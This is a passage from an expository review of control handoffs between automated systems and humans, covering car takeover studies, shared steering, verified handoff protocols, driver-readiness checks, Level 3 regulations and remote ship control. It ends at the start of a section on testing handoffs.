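Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues (2021), in *How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles?*, tested a staged handover with 19 students who played a typed guessing game while a simulated car drove itself. A spoken pre-alert warned them of a narrow road and a merge ahead. An emergency alert followed 7 or 22 seconds later and left them 8 seconds to take over, for a total of 15 or 30 seconds. In 71 of the 110 takeovers, the students looked at the road and then went back to the game before taking control.

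| | 15 seconds in total | 30 seconds in total |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in which the student went back to the game | 49% | 80% |
| Average time from the pre-alert to taking control | 9.8 seconds | 19.2 seconds |
| Takeovers in which the student started a new game | 0 of 55 | 11 of 55 |

The longer version gave the students 15 more seconds, and on average they used more than nine of them. They still had about 11 seconds left when they took control, compared with five in the shorter version, so the extra notice was not wasted. But a designer who doubles the notice should not expect drivers to spend twice as long preparing. The 11 new games are the most worrying result, because finishing a game is a natural moment to stop.

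In 19 of the 110 takeovers, time ran out before the student had taken control, and the simulator switched to manual driving anyway. A real car that did this would make an unverified handoff to someone who might still be typing. Real drivers would probably put the game down sooner, since the students faced an empty road on a computer screen and six of them had no driving licence. Every handoff came with two alerts, so the experiment does not show how often people go back and forth after a single request.

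Drivers may also wait for the last warning before taking over. Epple, Roche and Brandenburg (2018), in *The Sooner the Better*, studied a two-step request in which drivers could take over after a warning or wait for an alarm. A substantial number waited, which led to more crashes. Epple and colleagues suggest giving the alarm earlier or adding more steps to make drivers more aware of the situation. They also found that drivers reacted faster to sound alone than to sound combined with a visual message.

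The drivers who waited may have been slow responders who would have been late after a single request too, so this isn't evidence that two steps are worse than one. But it does show the danger of counting the time budget from the first message. If a car gives a warning 30 seconds before its limit and an alarm five seconds before it, a driver who waits for the alarm has only five seconds. The last step should therefore come early enough to work for someone who missed all the others.

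### How gradual transfer works

Stepped warnings help the driver understand what is happening, but not with physically taking the wheel. Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018), in *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, point out that steering can become unstable after a handoff even when the driver is watching the road. Under traded control, the motor that has been turning the wheel stops applying force all at once, and the driver has to find the right force immediately.

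The usual way to soften this is haptic shared control, in which the driver can feel through the steering wheel what the motor is doing. van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a controller that works like this:

1. The car chooses a path and works out the steering angle that would follow it.
2. The motor applies some or all of the torque (turning force) needed for that angle. At 100 percent the car steers itself, and at 0 percent it gives no help.
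3. The motor adds torque to correct any drift from the path.
4. The motor stiffens the wheel around the angle the car has chosen, as if springs held it there. The stiffer these virtual springs are, the harder it is for the driver to choose a different angle.

Leaving out the correction for drift, a simplified equation gives the torque *T* that a driver needs to hold the wheel still at an angle *θ*:

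*T* = *Kθ* − *sKθ*\* − *A*(*θ*\* − *θ*)

Here *θ*\* is the car's target angle, *K* is the wheel's own stiffness, *s* is the share of the torque that the motor supplies in step 2, and *A* is the stiffness of the virtual springs. When the driver's target angle is also *θ*\* and *s* is 1, the driver doesn't need to apply any force.

Suppose the automation is steering straight ahead, so *θ*\* is zero, but the driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees to avoid something. If *K* is 0.1 newton metres per degree, this takes 1 newton metre in manual driving. With virtual springs of 0.3 newton metres per degree it takes 4, and with springs of 0.1 it takes 2. *A* therefore sets how strongly the automation resists a driver who steers away from *θ*\*. To fade out the automation, the car lowers *s* and *A* to zero, which leaves only *Kθ*, the ordinary feel of the wheel.

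Wada (2020) describes a method in which the driver sets how quickly the car's steering guidance fades. After the takeover request, the car enters a "shared authority mode" when the driver acknowledges the request, for example by pressing a button, or when a set time has passed. The guidance then becomes weak enough for the driver and the car to steer together. Once the car detects that the driver means to steer, it weakens the guidance further in response to the driver's movements until the driver has full control. Wada reports that this makes the steering and the car more stable, even on bends, without much change in the driver's workload.

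The set time is a weak point because, if the shared mode begins without an acknowledgement, the car starts to reduce its steering guidance before confirming that the driver is holding the wheel. The guidance fades further only when the driver steers, which limits the danger.

### Shared control against traded control

van Dintel compared haptic shared control with traded control in a moving-base simulator. Thirty people played Angry Birds while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. They then had five or seven seconds to steer around a stationary vehicle, and each of them made ten takeovers with each method. Under traded control, a firm push on the wheel or the brake gave the driver full control. Under shared control, the same push reduced the guidance to a cooperative level, where it stayed until the driver switched it off.

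With shared control, the car's position in the lane varied less, its sideways acceleration was gentler, and drivers steered off a collision course sooner, but they passed closer to the stationary vehicle. The guidance always spread a lane change over four seconds. A driver who responded two seconds into a five-second time budget had only three seconds left, so the car reached the obstacle before the guidance had finished moving it over. The driver and the motor also pulled against each other more with a five-second time budget than with a seven-second one.

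There was one collision with shared control and four with traded control, which is little evidence that shared control is safer. If the two methods were equally safe, five collisions would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. In all five, the driver failed to react in time, and the two methods differ only after the driver reacts.

The results also have limitations. Van Dintel replaced each collision with the average of that driver's other takeovers, so the steering measures leave out the worst failures. Under traded control, an error gave drivers only five seconds' notice in 45 of the 150 takeovers that should have had seven, and van Dintel analysed these with the five-second takeovers. The thesis also mentions a 2019 study by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda that found no significant difference in lane position between shared control and a similar form of traded control.

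*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of two kinds of gradual transfer in a real car. Twenty-six people took over steering at 36 km/h on a closed three-lane course, either to stay in their lane or to change lanes. In one kind of transfer, the steering motor's torque fell at a fixed 2.5 newton metres per second. In the other, the motor guided the driver more actively while the driver's control was poor and gave only slight corrections once it had improved.

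With the adaptive fade, drivers reached steady steering 4.4 seconds after the request, compared with about eight seconds with the fixed fade. Their steering also varied less from person to person. The way a car hands over control therefore seems to matter a good deal. But both methods were gradual, so the experiment can't show that gradual transfer is better than traded control. Lv and colleagues also did not test emergencies.

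In both experiments, the motor was still helping during at least part of the measured period. The car may therefore have stayed steady because the motor was steering well, even if the driver was no readier than before. A better test would let the guidance fade completely and then measure how people drive without it.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, used failures that came without a takeover request. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h while the automation helped to steer. Each person made eight automated drives, four under traded control and four under shared control, and in every drive the automation steered towards a motorcyclist at some point. Under traded control, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control,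 and the automation began to take it back one second after the push stopped. Under shared control, the driver and the automation could both steer all the time.

Drivers reacted much sooner with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also came less close to hitting the motorcyclist and used less peak force. George and colleagues had expected the driver and the motor to work against each other less under shared control, but found no evidence of this.

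Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently for each method. Drivers under shared control also had less to take over, since they already had some control of the wheel when the automation failed. The experiment is probably better evidence for keeping a Level 2 driver involved than for gradual transfer to a Level 3 user who has been watching a film. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method and say that neither design represents the state of the art.

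### Who is in control in between?

Lu and de Winter define an authority transition as a change from one static state of driving to another. Gradual transfer adds a shared state between automatic and manual driving in which nobody is clearly in control. This raises the number of possible handoffs from two to six. The driver has one more state to misidentify, and in the shared state the driver and the automation may each leave a problem to the other.

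There is some evidence that drivers do this. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested a simple form of shared control in which the car gave equal weight to the driver's input and the automation's. If the driver brakes fully and the automation does nothing, the car gets half the braking. The 32 drivers in the simulator had to avoid a car that braked sharply in front of them.

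Drivers generally braked later with shared control than when they had full control, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the drivers were relying on the automation's help. The shortest time to collision was still longer on average with shared control, presumably because the automation made up for the delay. That is a good outcome as long as the automation does its share of the driving correctly.

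A driver's own impression of control is not a reliable guide either. In the experiment by George and colleagues, drivers who reacted later tended to report more control over the car, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Drivers said afterwards that they felt less in control when the car resisted them or seemed to have a different goal.

Stepped warnings leave the automation in control until the end, so this objection applies to them less, but they can still mislead drivers. In the experiment by Pampel and colleagues, drivers could not take over before the notice period ended. Those without a game to play kept their lane less steadily in the first seconds of manual driving. One explanation Pampel and colleagues offer is that these drivers had already been turning the wheel to try to switch the automation off. If so, they were acting as if they had control when they did not. A car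 can avoid this by letting the driver take over at any point after the first warning.

The best reply to the objection is that traded control also has an in-between state, but it is harder to see. Van Dintel cites research in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds after a traded handoff before their steering settled. During those seconds, the driver officially has full control and is clearly responsible, but can't yet drive normally. Gradual transfer at least gives the driver some help.

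The objection therefore seems stronger on responsibility than on safety. If the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active and the driver is liable otherwise, it is hard to say who should be responsible for a crash while the driver and the system share control. A driver who doesn't know who is responsible may also be slower to act.

Designers can make the shared state less confusing. George and colleagues recommend that drivers be able to intervene without effort, that the car signal its intentions through touch, sight or sound, and that the division of authority be clear. It would also help to keep the shared state short and to let control shift only towards the driver. Under the traded control in their experiment, a driver who relaxed for a second began to hand control back to the car without deciding to, which is likely to cause mode confusion.

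None of these experiments counted how often drivers were wrong about who was steering. Without that figure, nobody can say whether a shared state prevents more failures than it causes.

### Planned handoffs and emergencies

Stepped warnings work best for planned handoffs. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 2.2 km in a minute, so its sensors can't detect a crash ahead early enough to send a preparation request one minute before the car reaches it. In an emergency that leaves the driver five seconds, an extra warning step would use up time needed for steering.

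Gradual transfer might help in an emergency, because steering guidance doesn't require any extra notice. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, tested this in a simulator. Twenty-three people rode at 80 km/h until a pile of boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead, about four and a half seconds away. The takeover request came as the boxes fell. In half of the runs, the steering wheel then applied a light torque to guide the driver around them.

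| What the driver was doing before the request | Collisions without guidance | Collisions with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Reading colour words on a phone | 20 of 23 | 6 of 23 |
| Picking screws out of a bag of balls | 18 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Typing a text backwards on a phone | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

Across the four conditions combined, collisions fell from 68 to 28 with guidance. Drivers reacted significantly faster with guidance only when they had been reading colour words, so most of the benefit must have come from better steering after they reacted. The size of the effect may not carry over to real roads. Fifteen of the 23 people hit the boxes even when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that the simulated task was unusually hard.

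A more basic problem is that the guidance helped because the system had a safe path for the car, and a car with such a path could steer around the boxes by itself. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on sudden obstacles in which performance was best when the driver had no control, although drivers were less comfortable when the system had high authority. Their own results may therefore be better evidence for automatic emergency steering than for shared steering control. When a car hands over control because a sensor has failed or it can't interpret the scene, it may have no safe path to guide the driver along.

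Results from the experiment by Zhou and colleagues were also less consistent in emergencies. When the car ahead braked at the same moment as the takeover request, instead of a second later, results varied more between drivers, and several people crashed under shared control. Most drivers still did better with it. Their shortest time to collision was more than 0.2 seconds longer under shared control than under full control for 26 of the 32 drivers, and more than 0.2 seconds shorter for only one. Because a crash means a time of zero, at most one of the drivers who crashed under shared control could have avoided a crash by more than 0.2 seconds with full control. For the others, shared control apparently failed to prevent the crash but didn't cause it.

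The one driver who did clearly worse reported a much higher mental workload with shared control. Zhou and colleagues conclude that workload explains poor results and recommend training to reduce it, but one driver is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Another approach is to help only the drivers who need it. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts how well a driver will control the car in the first seconds after a handoff. The model estimates how accurately the driver judges distances, how strongly they respond to fast-approaching objects and how long they take to act, and updates these estimates as they steer and brake. In tests with 41 people, it detected more dangerous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not adapt.

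A car with such a model could give a competent driver full control immediately and share control only with a driver who was about to make a mistake. But Sun and colleagues tested only the model's predictions and did not test whether acting on them prevents crashes. The car would also need a way to determine what the driver should do instead. Until someone shows that shared control helps when the automation is uncertain which path to take, a safer design for emergencies is for the car to steer around the obstacle if it can, and otherwise to brake while requesting help.

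## Verifying a handoff while it happens

Stepped warnings and shared steering give a driver more time and help, but neither ensures that the driver is ready when the automation finally gives up control. The console switch at Nogales also transferred control regardless of the state of the second console. In a verified handoff, control stays where it is until the receiver has passed a series of checks.

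### A protocol in eight steps

| Step | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The sender signals that control needs to pass | A receiver who doesn't respond | A receiver who responds out of habit |
| Readiness check | Sensors or a question test whether the receiver can act | Sleep, an empty seat, eyes on a phone | A receiver who is looking but hasn't understood |
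| Matching of settings | The system compares or aligns the two sets of controls | Levers, targets or modes that differ | A setting that is wrong on both sides |
| Transfer of the picture | The sender passes on the current state, any faults and what comes next | Gaps that the receiver asks about | Anything the sender doesn't know |
| Explicit acceptance | The receiver does something that can only mean "I have control" | Two parties who each think the other is in control | Acceptance without understanding |
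| Release | The sender stops acting on the controls | A jump in speed, steering or output | A problem the sender had been hiding by correcting for it |
| Confirmation | Both sides see who has control, and the receiver's inputs take effect | A dead control or a lost message | Errors that develop later |
| Fallback | If any step fails or takes too long, the system makes itself safe | Nothing by itself | Any failure that the other steps missed |

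The three checks that verify a handoff don't cover whether the person or system taking over has a picture of the situation. A driver can be wide awake, have both hands on the wheel and be certain who is driving, but still not know about the broken-down lorry around the bend.

These steps take time, and there is little time in an emergency. A system can do part of the work in advance by monitoring readiness and keeping settings matched throughout the trip. It then has the information to choose between a takeover request and the fallback when an emergency happens. But the driver can't get most of the picture of the situation, or accept control, until then. Five seconds is probably too short for both, which is another reason for a car to start its fallback at once in an emergency.

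### Matching the settings

Bumpless transfer, a technique from process control, is a good solution to mismatched settings. In a chemical plant, an operator and an automatic controller may take turns setting the same valve. While the operator has control, the idle controller keeps adjusting its own output to match the operator's, so the valve doesn't move when control passes back.

Take a tank that should be at 100°C but is at 98°C, with an operator holding the steam valve 60 percent open. A common type of controller sets the valve by adding two terms:

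Valve opening = 4 × error + stored sum

The error is the number of degrees below the target, here 2, so the first term is 8. The stored sum accumulates past errors. Suppose it grows by 0.04 points per second for each degree of error, or 0.08 points per second here, and that it stood at 52 when the operator took over. At that moment, the controller's output was 8 + 52 = 60 percent, the same as the operator's.

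| After ten minutes of manual control | Stored sum | Controller's output | Valve when control passes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracking | 52 + 48 = 100 | 108, limited to 100 | Jumps from 60 to 100 percent |
| With tracking | 60 − 8 = 52 | 60 | Stays at 60 percent |

Without tracking, the controller keeps adding up an error it can't correct, and it opens the valve fully as soon as it gets control. Tracking prevents this by continually resetting the stored sum to whatever value makes the two outputs equal. After the switch, the valve opens by about five points in the first minute if the temperature doesn't change, which gives the operator time to notice a mistake.

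Tracking is easy in software because the stored sum is only a number. A physical lever needs a motor to move it, or a lockout that blocks the transfer until somebody moves it by hand. Either would have prevented the Nogales engine failure. Matching a driver's steering force to the automation's is harder, because the driver can feel how hard the automation has been pushing against a crosswind only if they are already holding the wheel.

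Bumpless transfer makes a handoff smooth, but the output it preserves may be wrong. Some controllers also make the target follow the measured temperature during manual control, so that the error is zero when automatic control resumes. The tank in the example would then settle at 98°C, with no jump to show that the target had changed.

A smooth handover of the controls can also come too late to help. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its right outer engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further left. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered, according to the NTSB's report. A useful match of settings would therefore include how much the sender is compensating, with a warning well before it reaches its limit.

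### Checking that the receiver is ready

Cars can use sensors to check whether a driver is ready to take over. A gaze camera, usually with infrared light, tracks the driver's eyes and head to estimate where the driver is looking. It can detect closed eyes or a driver reading a phone, but dark glasses, low sun or an arm across the lens can stop it from working. Posture sensors in the seat, or a camera with a wider view, can detect an empty seat or a driver who has turned to face the back.

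Sensors that check for hands on the steering wheel come in two types. One measures turning force, so it can miss a light grip on a straight road and can register a hanging weight as a hand. The other detects touch through the rim's electrical properties, but it may register a resting knee as a hand. The Tesla owner with his elbow on the armrest had passed the sensor's check without showing that he was paying attention.

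All of these sensors can pass a driver who isn't ready or flag one who is, but the accuracy of the hardware is only part of the problem. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 drivers are unready when a takeover request comes, and a camera flags 90 percent of them along with 5 percent of the ready drivers. It passes 10 unready drivers and 855 ready ones, so about 1.2 percent of those it passes are unready.

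Suppose that half of the 100 unready drivers are looking at the road but haven't understood it. The camera can flag only the other 50, and it catches 90 percent of them, so it passes 55 unready drivers, or 6 percent of everyone it passes. Even a camera that tracked eyes perfectly would pass the 50 who are looking at the road. A camera's published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects readiness if that figure measures only how well it tracks eyes.

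False alarms limit how strict the check can be. If a car tests the driver every 30 seconds and wrongly flags a ready driver 5 percent of the time, it will give six false warnings an hour. Requiring the driver to pass checks by two such sensors would catch more unready drivers, but it would nearly double the false warnings if the sensors' errors were independent. Drivers who get that many warnings will probably start to ignore them or look for ways to avoid triggering them.

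### Why a hand on the wheel is not understanding

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested how much a driver's state explains a takeover. In a simulator, 38 people took over after a spoken request because either a pedestrian had walked into the road or a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Before the request, they were doing nothing, holding a conversation or doing an auditory memory task.

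The type of hazard mattered much more than the task. After their first input, drivers with no other task took an estimated 15.1 seconds to finish dealing with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to finish dealing with the blocked lane. The memory task changed the time for the pedestrian by less than 0.1 seconds, although the margin of error was about 2.4 seconds either way.

This suggests that readiness depends on the situation as well as the person. A driver may be ready to steer around a parked wreck but not to deal with a pedestrian who is still walking, and a camera pointed at the driver can't distinguish these two kinds of readiness. But part of the difference must come from the hazards, because a moving pedestrian takes longer to deal with however alert the driver is. The result also doesn't apply to someone watching a film, since both tasks left the drivers' eyes free.

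In the study, Azimi and colleagues counted manual control as starting when the driver first moved a pedal by more than 1 percent or the wheel by more than one degree. This low threshold is a sensible way to separate an action from sensor noise, but a startled twitch would also meet it. A button press is no better as proof of control. It shows little more than that the driver has noticed the request, and the Delft experiment suggested that drivers who press quickly may still be slow to take real control.

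Body sensors might measure what a camera can't see, but Azimi and colleagues' results were hard to interpret. Drivers rated the memory task as *less* mentally demanding than doing nothing. They also had fewer bursts of sweat-gland activity, a common sign of arousal, during the task, but the rate per minute didn't differ significantly, so the recording periods may just have been shorter. A mistake in the procedure lost the brain recordings of nine people, and the eye tracker stopped working for two others. If a car's readiness sensor fails, the safe rule is to treat the driver as unready.

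A better test of understanding would ask for an answer that depends on the situation. For example, a car could announce that the right lane is closed ahead and wait for the driver to signal left. If the driver signals right or just grabs the wheel, they have failed the check while there is still time to act. This would suit planned handoffs better than emergencies, because the exchange could easily take several seconds.

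### Accepting control out loud

Pilots in two-seat training aircraft hand over control using a three-step exchange that the US Federal Aviation Administration teaches. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other replies, "I have the flight controls," and the first repeats, "You have the flight controls." The first pilot keeps flying until the other replies. The exchange ends with a glance to see whose hands are on the controls.

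The exchange is meant to ensure that exactly one pilot is flying. On Air France 447, the right-seat copilot took back control without saying anything, so his colleague had no cue that his own inputs no longer counted. The same copilot had correctly said "I have the controls" when the autopilot disconnected, but this established only who was flying, not whether he understood what the aircraft was doing.

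When messages can get lost, as on a radio link, it matters when each side releases or takes control. If the sender releases control only when the acceptance arrives, and the receiver starts to act as soon as they accept, somebody has control even if a message gets lost. If the acceptance is lost, both have control for a moment, and if the final confirmation is lost, the receiver already has control. If the sender instead lets go after making the request and the receiver waits for confirmation, a lost message can leave nobody in control. Overlap is also dangerous, since two people can steer in opposite directions, but it is usually easier to notice than a gap.

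In air traffic control, pilots accept an instruction by repeating its content. When a controller tells a pilot to descend to a certain altitude, the pilot reads the altitude back and the controller listens for mistakes. A reply of "roger" would show only that the pilot had heard something. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined about 5,000 transmissions from American control centres and found that fewer than 1 percent led to a communication error.

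Controllers also make what the industry calls hear-back errors, in which they fail to notice a wrong read-back. If pilots read back one instruction in 100 incorrectly and controllers missed 30 percent of those mistakes (an illustrative figure), about one instruction in 330 would go wrong without anyone noticing. The two errors are probably not independent. A pilot who expects the usual altitude may hear it when the controller says a different one, and the controller may then miss the mistake because they expect a correct read-back.

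Read-back works for software too. Some websites require users to type a project's name before they can delete it. This is slower than pressing a key, but it forces users to look at what they are about to delete, so it suits the few permission requests for actions that nobody can undo. If a coding agent required it at every step, users would soon copy the words without reading them.

### Passing on the picture

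The best evidence that a structured handoff can prevent harm comes from hospitals. I-PASS is a checklist for doctors at a change of shift. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the important points, so I-PASS includes a read-back.

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of a handoff programme in nine children's hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions before and after the programme began.

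| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, or about one fewer harmed patient for every 70 admissions. The spoken handoff took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the gain didn't come from longer conversations.

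The trial had no comparison hospitals over the same months, so other improvements could explain some of the drop. Unpreventable harm barely changed, which is some evidence against that explanation, because a general change in how sick the patients were should have affected it too. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme combined the checklist with training and observation, so the trial can't show how much the read-back contributed. The trial also covered planned handoffs between trained people, whereas a driver with ten seconds to take over doesn't have time to go through five headings.

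The next question is who should write the summary. A machine's log is precise but covers only what its designers chose to record, while a person knows why things happened but forgets details. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, built a system that combines the two:

1. It turns the log and the person's written report into simple statements, such as "Lily is in Room 1".
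2. It matches the statements and marks each as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or disputed.
3. It removes statements that later events have overtaken. If the log shows that Lily received her medicine, "Lily needs medicine" disappears.
4. A language model writes a report from what is left.

To test it, 13 students each played a ten-minute game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients, interrupted midway by a memory puzzle. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor. Bishop and colleagues scored each report against the true state of the game, estimating separately how much searching it would save the successor and how much effort its false statements would waste.

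| Source of the report | Search effort saved (median) | Effort wasted by false statements (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The player alone | 159 | 136 |
| The log alone | Significantly less than the combined report | 0 |
| Log and player, combined in steps | 549 | 46 |
| Log and player, given directly to the same language model | About the same as the combined report | 180 |

The combined report saved much more effort than the player's own report, and it added about a quarter as many false statements as the version that skipped the matching steps. Most of its remaining errors came from the players. Cross-checking catches errors only where the two sources overlap, and the log didn't record conversations, so it couldn't contradict a player who misremembered what a patient had asked for.

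Bishop and colleagues also calculated an error score that counts false statements three times as heavily as missing ones. The median score was lowest for the log alone, at 275, compared with 370 for the combined report and 1,151 for the players' own reports. The researchers chose the factor of three themselves and didn't base their conclusions on it. But a receiver who would act immediately on a false statement may well be better off with a shorter, purely factual report.

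The advantage of the matching steps also depended on the language model. The main results come from GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model. When Bishop and colleagues gave both sources directly to the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the total cost was 203, slightly lower than the 233 with the matching steps. The steps still let people trace each statement to its source, although the finished reports didn't show readers those sources.

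No successor used these reports, so the scores are predictions of how useful the reports would be. Advice also doesn't count toward the scores. About 35 percent of the average player's report was strategy, such as dealing with one patient at a time, and the system mostly left it out. A sensible design would put the checked facts first and the outgoing person's advice underneath, in their own words and marked as unchecked.

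### What the rules require of Level 3 cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. It governs the car's design but not what the driver may do behind the wheel, which falls under national traffic law.

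The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and requires most of the steps in the protocol. Before any request, the car has to monitor whether the driver is available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car has to start a transition demand.

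| Time after the transition demand starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The warning begins, and built-in screens stop showing films and other distractions |
| By 4 seconds | The warning becomes stronger |
| From 10 seconds | The car may begin to stop by itself if the driver hasn't responded |
| From 13 seconds | The car may change lanes as part of that manoeuvre, or earlier in some cases |

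A driver who takes the wheel to accept control must also appear attentive. The car needs to detect only one sign of attention, which can be a gaze directed mainly at the road, a look at the mirrors, or a head turned mainly towards the driving task. This is much better than checking only for hands on the wheel, but the driver in the earlier example who looked without understanding would still pass.

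The regulation also includes a modest form of matching. While the system is active, it must control the wipers, lights and demister as needed, so that a driver who takes over can see out. The regulation also addresses the worst kind of unverified handoff, one just before a crash. The system must brake or steer to reduce the risk of a collision, and it may not switch itself off just because the collision has become hard to avoid. A Level 3 car would break this rule if it gave up control less than a second before impact, as Autopilot did on average in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

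Under UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, Level 2 systems support the driver without replacing them, so responsibility for control never transfers and there is legally no handoff to verify. In practice, steering does pass back and forth between the driver and the system, so some of the most common handoffs have the weakest protocol.

China's GB 44721-2026 applies to Level 3 and Level 4 cars from 1 July 2027. Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over, according to the newspaper Beijing Business Today. The standard also requires a minimum-risk strategy, safe activation and exit, and clear signals for whether the system is ready, active or off. Manufacturers must explain to users how their role changes when the system hands over control. The standard also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode.

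"Ability to take over" is a stricter requirement than "available", since a driver can be awake and in the right seat but unable to take over safely. Whether the Chinese rule catches more unready drivers depends on what counts as proof in its tests. Overall, the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and outside laboratories will run track, road and simulator tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence.

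Chinese law may soon also make the exact moment of release matter more. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, summarizes a draft traffic law published in August 2026. The guide's compiler used language models to help make it and describes it as not authoritative. Under the draft law, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the system is active, and would have to prove any claim that the system wasn't to blame. Manufacturers would then have a financial reason to release control early, and drivers would have a reason to accept it late. A time-stamped record of the request, the acceptance and the release would help settle disputes over who had control when a violation occurred.

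### From a failed handoff to a safe stop

If a driver doesn't respond, the fallback has to do several things in order. UN Regulation 157 provides most of the details:

1. **Keep control.** The car goes on driving during the transition demand and doesn't let go when time runs out.
2. **Warn other traffic and slow down.** The hazard lights come on, and the car aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
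3. **Choose a place to stop.** It may be the hard shoulder, an emergency bay, the slowest lane or, if there is nothing better, the car's own lane.
4. **Change lanes only if that lowers the risk.** The car normally waits three seconds after starting the manoeuvre, then uses its indicator instead of the hazard lights until it has finished.
5. **Stop and stay stopped.** The hazard lights stay on, and the car doesn't move off again without input from a person.

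The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. If the car or its driving system has a severe failure, the fallback can begin without the ten-second wait.

At 130 km/h, a car that drives on for ten seconds and then brakes at the maximum rate travels 524 metres before stopping, compared with about 200 metres at 60 km/h. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car has to start the transition demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody takes over. For an unplanned event such as a load falling from a truck, it has to react when it detects the event and may need to brake at once.

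Stopping in a lane is much more dangerous at motorway speeds than in a traffic jam. The United Nations text therefore allows a top speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the fallback. This makes Level 3 at higher speeds more like Level 4, because the car needs sensors to the side and rear and a way to judge whether the next lane is clear. Being able to change lanes still doesn't guarantee a good place to stop, and a sensor failure may have caused the fallback.

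### Ships controlled from the shore

Remote control of ships has the same problem on a slower timescale. A remote operator sits in a control centre, usually on land, and either steers the vessel or supervises it and steps in when necessary. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Some supervisors decide when to take over, while others wait for a takeover request from the ship. Those who wait are more likely to be out of the loop when the request comes.

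Taking over control of a ship is slow. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on highly automated inland vessels where takeovers were expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For ordinary merchant ships, a survey estimated that responding and understanding the situation takes minutes, partly because the person may have to walk to the controls. Ships often have minutes to spare, but a small ferry in a busy harbour may not.

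Most control centres now assign one operator to one vessel, but operators may also have several to watch. In a controlled study that Christensen and colleagues cite, people performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and their performance also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. Rules for cars already allow similar workloads. The Chinese city of Jiangmen requires at least one remote safety officer for every three test vehicles, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A readiness check for an operator supervising several vessels has to establish whether they are free as well as awake, because two vessels may need help at once.

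The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships follows much the same protocol as the car rules. If a ship leaves the conditions it can handle, it must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. A person must be able to take control immediately at any time, and the navigation system can't change the voyage plan without approval. The code will be voluntary at first. Zhang and colleagues report that its adoption is scheduled for May 2026.

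The draft code does not specify what the ship should do in the seconds or minutes before somebody takes over. Holding position may be the wrong choice next to a burning boat, and a collision-avoidance system that works only with distances and speeds can't recognize a flag warning of divers in the water. Christensen and colleagues built a system in which a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, uses the camera view to select a cautious route over open water from a short list, or to stay put. The operator can override it with a joystick at any moment.

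In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the system's choices matched what people considered acceptable better than those of simple geometric rules, and it moved the vessel further from fires. Models that answered within ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. At five knots, a vessel travels about 26 metres in ten seconds, which is acceptable in open water but not beside a quay.

A live harbour run showed that the whole chain, from alert to fallback to joystick, could work, but not how often it would fail. The system relied on cameras alone, so fog or darkness could disable the fallback when the operator could also see least. Letting the model choose from a short list of safe routes is better than letting it steer freely, because the list limits the damage a bad choice can do.

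## Testing handoffs before use and monitoring them in service

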